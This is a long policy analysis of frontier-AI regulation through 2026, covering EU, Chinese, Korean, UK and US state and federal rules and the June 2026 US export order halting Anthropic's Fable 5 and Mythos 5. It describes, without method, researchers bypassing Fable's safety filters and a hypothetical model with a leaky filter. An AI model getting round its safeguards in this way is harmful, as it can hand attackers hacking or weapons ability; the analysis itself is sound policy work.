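Any case could depend on an exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it covers risks from a model's "development."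 But the duty falls on providers of general-purpose models, and an unreleased model arguably doesn't meet that definition. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in Europe when the company tested it.

The EU's rules apply more readily to internal use than to testing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they can cover a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. If Tarn used an unreleased model to run its European customer service, for example, it probably could not claim to be doing research.

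The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 outside scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model, and the office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

### China's test before launch

China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which usually runs its own tests and then sends the file to Beijing. The company cannot legally open its service to the public until it completes this process, so the process works as prior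 approval, although officials call it filing. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only to people abroad.

A technical standard published in February 2024 shows what the company has to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values," discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The first group includes inciting people to overthrow the government, harming the country's image and promoting violence or pornography. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then has to meet three targets:

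| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| General questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last target prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The company must also check its training data and may not use a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. A national standard with similar tests took effect in November 2025.

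Tarn-4 might well pass. The 2024 standard advises developers to watch for models that deceive people or help make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. The pass marks are also designed for a different kind of harm. A censor may tolerate a chatbot that gives the wrong political answer once in 20 attempts, because the censor can delete the result, but a model that gives out a virus recipe that often is dangerous, because an attacker needs only one. China has therefore shown that a government can run prior approval for hundreds of AI services, but not that it can recognize a catastrophic risk.

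The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. These figures exclude applications built on a model that has already passed, which need only a simpler registration.

Further rules for services that imitate a human personality or companion took effect on July 15, 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user talked of suicide. It would also have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These rules, too, concern a chatbot's effect on its users and have little to do with the underlying model's capability.

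### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover exports of the weights and source code of models trained on "important data," meaning data whose leak might endanger national security or social stability, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is large enough to be covered, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Companies would need a license to export these technologies. They could not export the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

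According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export rules would count running a covered model on servers abroad as an export, but not letting foreign customers use a model through a programming interface. The draft therefore treats weights as more sensitive than hosted access. But it exempts open-source technology that is already public and provides simplified procedures, such as automatic licenses, for other open-source exports. If officials granted those licenses to every open-weight model, the rules would do little to slow the spread of Chinese weights.

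The licensing rules were only a draft, open for comment for a month, but the registration requirement took effect immediately. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list is in force. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license.

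### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare for incidents and report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply only if the model also meets conditions about how advanced and risky it is, and officials said when the law took effect that no existing model met all the conditions. Tarn would not need permission to release its model. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

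The United Kingdom has one of the world's best-staffed government testing groups, the AI Security Institute, but no law requires developers to let it test their models. Companies have given the institute access to some models before release under voluntary agreements. If it finds that a model's safety filter fails, it can report the problem but cannot delay the release. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The government's AI update of September 7, 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

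### Did the rules delay releases or raise costs?

Companies delayed or withheld some AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In 2024 Meta barred people and companies in the EU from using the weights of its new models that could interpret images, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

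These delays are documented, but the reasons for them come partly from the companies themselves. A company can also delay a release to put pressure on lawmakers or because it isn't ready. All three cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and mostly involved privacy or competition law, so they are weak evidence about the effect of safety rules. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe on the same day as in the United States, five days after the duties took effect, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

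Most estimates of compliance costs cover other parts of the Act. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had misused their figures. Neither estimate measures the cost of testing a frontier model. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU later postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and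 August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

The clearest delay in China affected Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, which the company presented in March 2023 but could not open to everyone until August 31, when the first group of companies received approval. Officials were still writing the rules for most of those five months, so a later applicant would not necessarily have waited as long. Companies responded to the rules on human-like services even before those rules took effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba had said they would disable custom agents with human-like personalities.

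The filing rules have not kept Chinese developers from catching up with American ones. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, well after the rules began, and other Chinese companies narrowed the gap further in the summer of 2026. They might have moved faster without the rules, but the shortage of advanced chips probably held them back more. Many also published their models' weights, which the rules do little to slow because they cover services for the Chinese public.

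## State laws in the United States and the fight over federal preemption, 2024–2026

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, so the binding American rules come from the states. In 2024 California's legislature voted to make dangerous releases illegal, but the governor vetoed the bill. The state laws passed since then make developers publish safety plans, follow them and report accidents, but let developers decide what to release. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried several times to override even these laws.

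### California's bill against dangerous releases

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), it required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for others to judge whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," according to Inside Global Tech.

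The most important clause of California's *SB 1047* barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill would not have required developers to get permission before releasing a model. Tarn, the imaginary company whose model can help with a biological weapon, would have decided for itself whether the risk was reasonable. If the attorney general learned about the leaky filter in time and disagreed, the state could have sued and asked a judge to stop the release. If the release caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training. Training Tarn-4 cost about $420 million, at $2 an hour for an H100 chip, so Tarn could have been fined up to about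 $42 million. But the bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable, so judges would have had to decide that case by case.

The shutdown duty applied only to models that developers directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A company that published its weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. Developers of open-weight models were still among the bill's fiercest critics, because it required them to consider what others might do with a model after removing its safety filter.

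The AI industry was divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. After lawmakers adopted some of its suggestions, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

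Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024).

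The complaint that the bill ignored where a model is used makes sense for software that approves loans or reads medical scans. It makes less sense for Tarn-4, because a terrorist could get a virus recipe from it on an ordinary laptop. Newsom was right that a threshold based on computing power misses some dangerous models, but that is a reason to cover more models, not to exempt the large ones. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It differed from the earlier bill mainly in what it required of companies above that threshold.

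### From a duty not to release to a duty to publish

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and outside assessment. A California Assembly committee analysis that year warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities suddenly jumped. A disclosure law is a compromise between waiting and acting, because it gives officials evidence before they have to decide whether to block anything.

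Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but has no shutdown requirement and no ban on unreasonable risk. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a prohibition very similar to the one in SB 1047.

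New York dropped that prohibition on deployment too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, and the legislature made the changes in early 2026. The final version follows SB 53 closely, but New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

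| | May a developer release a model that poses an unreasonable risk? | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, or 30% for a repeat |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | No | 72 hours | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat |
| SB 53 | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
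| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 would have been, because a prosecutor only has to show that Tarn broke its own promises, not that it took an unreasonable risk. But a cautious company that makes strict promises risks fines that a careless company can avoid by promising little. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Tarn takes in $1 million in less than five hours, so a single fine of that size would hardly deter it, although a court might count several violations.

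### Annual audits

SB 53 relies mostly on what developers say about themselves. Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires annual outside audits.

A yearly audit would probably miss a particular release. If the audit's date is set independently of Tarn-4's launch, the chance that it falls in the six weeks before the launch is only about 12 percent. The audit is more useful for finding habits, such as a company repeatedly ignoring its own testers.

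The value of an audit also depends on the auditor, and two California measures of September 2026 address that problem. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private organizations that would certify developers' safety measures. In that version, certification would also have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have encouraged companies to invite inspection, but also to look for the most lenient inspector. AB 1405 started as a proposal to require AI auditors to register with a state agency and meet standards of independence, and to let the public file complaints about their misconduct.

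### What a state can do about Tarn-4

Suppose Tarn announces that it will release Tarn-4 in California in six weeks with its leaky filter. Tarn doesn't need permission from any state official, and SB 53 doesn't let California suspend the model for being too dangerous.

California can make Tarn publish its framework and a report on Tarn-4's risks, and can fine Tarn for lying about those risks or violating the framework. The attorney general could also ask a court for an order under the state's general law against unlawful and deceptive business practices, perhaps arguing that a release in breach of the framework is unlawful. That argument is untested, and it would fail if the framework allowed the release. The state can also refuse to buy Tarn-4 for its agencies, which might matter to Tarn but would not keep the model from anyone else.

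People hurt by a model can sue, and prosecutors can investigate, but by then an open-weight model could not be recalled. A state that wanted to stop a release in advance would need a new law, and an order covering the whole country might violate the constitutional limits on regulating business in other states.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules in return. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the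 Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add the preemption language to the annual defense bill, but the final bill left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. A state can also lose some federal broadband money if its AI laws are "onerous." The order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC pointed out within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing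 federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier-AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

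Political pressure seems to have done more than legal argument to block or weaken state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's frontier-safety bill, and the bill failed in the Senate. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had ruled. But Colorado had already postponed the original act once before Trump's order, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The order didn't stop New York, Connecticut or Illinois from passing AI laws.

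### What the bills in Congress would displace

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them.

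The sponsors' documents said that the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Under the draft, federal rules on transparency and audits would have replaced the states' rules, and state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal ones. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

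The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced on July 23, narrowed the clause. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. The new clause drops the three-year limit, so it would be permanent.

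The clause's scope is also unclear. The word "new" could mean only obligations that a state creates after the act passes, which would spare SB 53. The sponsors clearly don't intend that, because the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, which supports the sponsors' reading, but a court might still have to decide.

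The clause would also stop a state from requiring state approval before a release. But a state could argue that it may still pass a flat prohibition like the one in SB 1047, because such a law is not plainly a disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting rule. Tarn would reply that the prohibition conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and might well win.

The rules on incident reporting leave a more practical gap. The ban on state rules covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If thieves stole a small model that Tarn had trained to copy Tarn-4's skill with viruses, neither the FRONTIER Act nor a state safety law could require anyone to report the theft.

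Carson's group, ARI, published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Trahan changed the clause again after the November elections. In her November 19 outline, she calls for "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Politico reported on them. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

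| Attempt | What states would lose | For how long | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws | Ten years | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Some broadband money; any law the task force defeats in court | Until a president revokes it | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws aimed at developing models | Three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
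| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Permanently | Pending |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Not stated | No full text |

### One national rule or many state rules

A developer trains one model for the whole country, so conflicting state rules can be expensive. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave the example of laws that require a service to check its users' ages and others that restrict the personal information it could use to do so. He added that small companies would find such conflicts hardest to afford (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

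CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few of them concern catastrophic risk, and New York largely copied California's rules when it amended the RAISE Act. Schruers's complaint is therefore better supported for AI laws in general than for frontier-safety laws.

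In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues on democratic grounds that while Congress does nothing, California's legislature governs 300 million Americans who never agreed to its laws. This is a serious objection to a state ban on releases, since a developer might withhold a model everywhere to avoid breaking one state's law. It is weaker against SB 53, because people in Ohio lose little when Tarn publishes a safety report in California.

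If each of the fifty states could block releases and had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one state would block the model. The federal government can also use classified weapons information that a state agency would rarely see.

Supporters of state laws answer that the choice so far has been between state rules and no binding rules. President Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months because his successor could revoke it, while SB 53 stays in force whoever is president. States can also try different rules and let Congress copy the ones that work. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Better training methods could make much smaller models dangerous in that time, and if a state could not change its rules, they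 might not cover those models.

The states have provided only modest protection, however. Legislatures in two of the largest states voted to forbid unreasonably dangerous releases, but both governors kept the prohibition out of the final law. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while keeping state control over matters such as fraud and children's safety. So he and Schruers disagree less about which government should regulate releases like Tarn-4's than about what states may do until Congress acts.

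Butler, who also took part in the debate, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Trahan's floor would come close to this, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. New York makes developers report an incident within 72 hours, which is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. But its largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, while the FRONTIER Act would allow that much per day. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, New York's deadline could survive even if its fines did not. Developers would then have to follow the strictest deadline in any state, so a floor would give Schruers's members only part of the uniformity they want.

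## How Washington halted two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. Lawmakers were arguing at the time over which government should regulate frontier models. Congress had passed no law for halting the release of an AI model, so the department relied on its power over exports. The National Law Review calls this the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model.

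### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Two months earlier, Anthropic had decided on its own that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Willison (2026) reported on April 7, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

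Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). This delay gave outsiders specific flaws to fix, unlike OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019.

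The government soon gained a say in who could use the model. On April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

The White House was meanwhile preparing an executive order on testing models before release. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but his staff called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, had all spoken to the president since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

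Five days later, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise in an emergency and probably overreach. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days after their warning.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The May draft had invited developers to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The final order cut the maximum to 30 days (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Developers had recently released six models in three months, so with 90 days for each, officials might have had to review several at once. But 30 days is a short time to find and fix a serious problem.

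The order is mostly about cybersecurity. Besides the voluntary review and its classified hacking test, it directs agencies to protect their own networks and sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate fixes for software flaws.

Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI." Section 3(c) of the order rejects that idea by disclaiming mandatory licensing, but it only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority to require a license. They may still require one under another law. Section 5 of the text published by the White House also preserves every power agencies already had, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

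Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing because it was voluntary. Adam Thierer, the critic of licensing, thought it was not really voluntary. Within two weeks, Thierer seemed closer to the truth than Sanders.

### From launch to return

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick bars access by foreign nationals without a license; Anthropic disables both models |
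| June 18 | Four members of the House send Lutnick 12 questions |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Lutnick lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has filters that block dangerous requests about hacking, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anyone who completely defeated Fable's filters would therefore have something close to Mythos.

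Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. His order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans as well.

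Washington first relaxed the restrictions on June 26, which helped more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The change also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the model the public had been using, stayed offline until July 1.

### The dispute over the bypass

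The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Administration officials similarly said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If they were right, people could use a public product to get the abilities that Anthropic had withheld since April.

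Anthropic described a much smaller problem. The researchers had induced Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and its test covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have gotten more from Fable with the same method.

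Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the department's technical experts had a higher opinion of Fable than the Commerce Secretary's order suggested.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic could probably have built it while Fable stayed online, though the order gave the company a strong reason to hurry.

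Anthropic also objected more broadly that every developer's safeguards have some weakness, so a government that recalled a model for any narrow bypass would stop all frontier releases. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft score depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have helped in June only if both sides had also shared their evidence, because they disagreed about how much ability the bypass unlocked.

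### When access to a chatbot counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules and usually publishes a list of what needs a license. But it can instead send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

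If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled technology to a visiting colleague from abroad, the colleague can take the knowledge home. US export rules therefore treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US permanent residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose.

The legal question is what Anthropic releases when a foreigner uses Fable. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

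- **The weights.** These fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But a customer of a hosted model never receives them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Certain answers.** An answer might count as technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. That would justify restricting those answers, but Lutnick restricted two whole models.
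- **Access to the model.** Lutnick's order depended on this interpretation, which is the hardest to reconcile with earlier practice.

BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

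The government's best answer may be that a foreign laboratory can eventually acquire some of the technology through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's replies. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

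Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first lets BIS require a license when an export might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. That could justify keeping Fable from a Chinese spy agency, but he applied it to Canadians too. The second allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Rozenshtein called the order's legal authority plausible, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The grounds in the letter made the order look weaker, because they didn't clearly support a worldwide restriction on access.

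Export control is also poorly suited to a model like Tarn-4, the imaginary model that can help make a biological weapon. If Tarn checked its customers' nationality, Americans could keep using the model, including any who were terrorists. And because the rules exempt software that has already spread widely, an order might have no effect once Tarn had published the weights. BIS would have to act before publication, as the Dutch government did when it required an export license for a bird flu paper.

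### What the speed achieved

Supporters of emergency powers can point out that the government stopped a widely used product on the day it raised its concerns with the company. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. A Commerce spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) praised what the department had done "in just two weeks" to protect American security and leadership in AI. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and obeyed immediately.

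Whether the shutdown made anyone safer depends on what the disputed bypass allowed. The order closed a dangerous gap if the bypass unlocked Mythos, but if other public models could do the same things, attackers lost very little while defenders lost their best tool. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was obstructing defensive work.

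Allied governments were also using Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because it cut off these allies while the administration was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### Notice, reasons, equal treatment and appeal

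A sudden order can be fair in an emergency, but the company should soon learn what it did wrong and have a prompt way to dispute it.

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. An official told Fox Business that the company didn't take the government's concerns seriously. A person close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. Several people told Fox Business that the government had described the launch as the first test case for the June 2 order. But agencies had until August 1 to design the order's review process, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

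The government did worse at giving reasons. Lutnick cited the law but did not explain why the models were dangerous, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick asked for the technical evidence, the standard he had applied and the criteria for lifting the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, both sponsors of AI bills.

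Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and referred to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require. Officials had good reason not to publish instructions for defeating Fable's safeguards, but they could have given Anthropic the evidence in writing and told the public what standard the model had failed.

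Without a published standard, it is difficult to judge whether the government treated developers equally. Anthropic claimed that rival models could do the same things, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on them. Other developers were also under pressure, but through requests and reviews rather than the criminal penalties Anthropic faced. Mayer Brown notes that on June 26 another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI had complained that government reviews of its model were unsustainable.

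Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate with the department that had issued the order. It could also apply for a license, but ordinary court review was unlikely if the department refused. The lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. He lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gives a court less reason to decide the case. Legion can reply that he reserved the right to reimpose them.

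### Was it retaliation?

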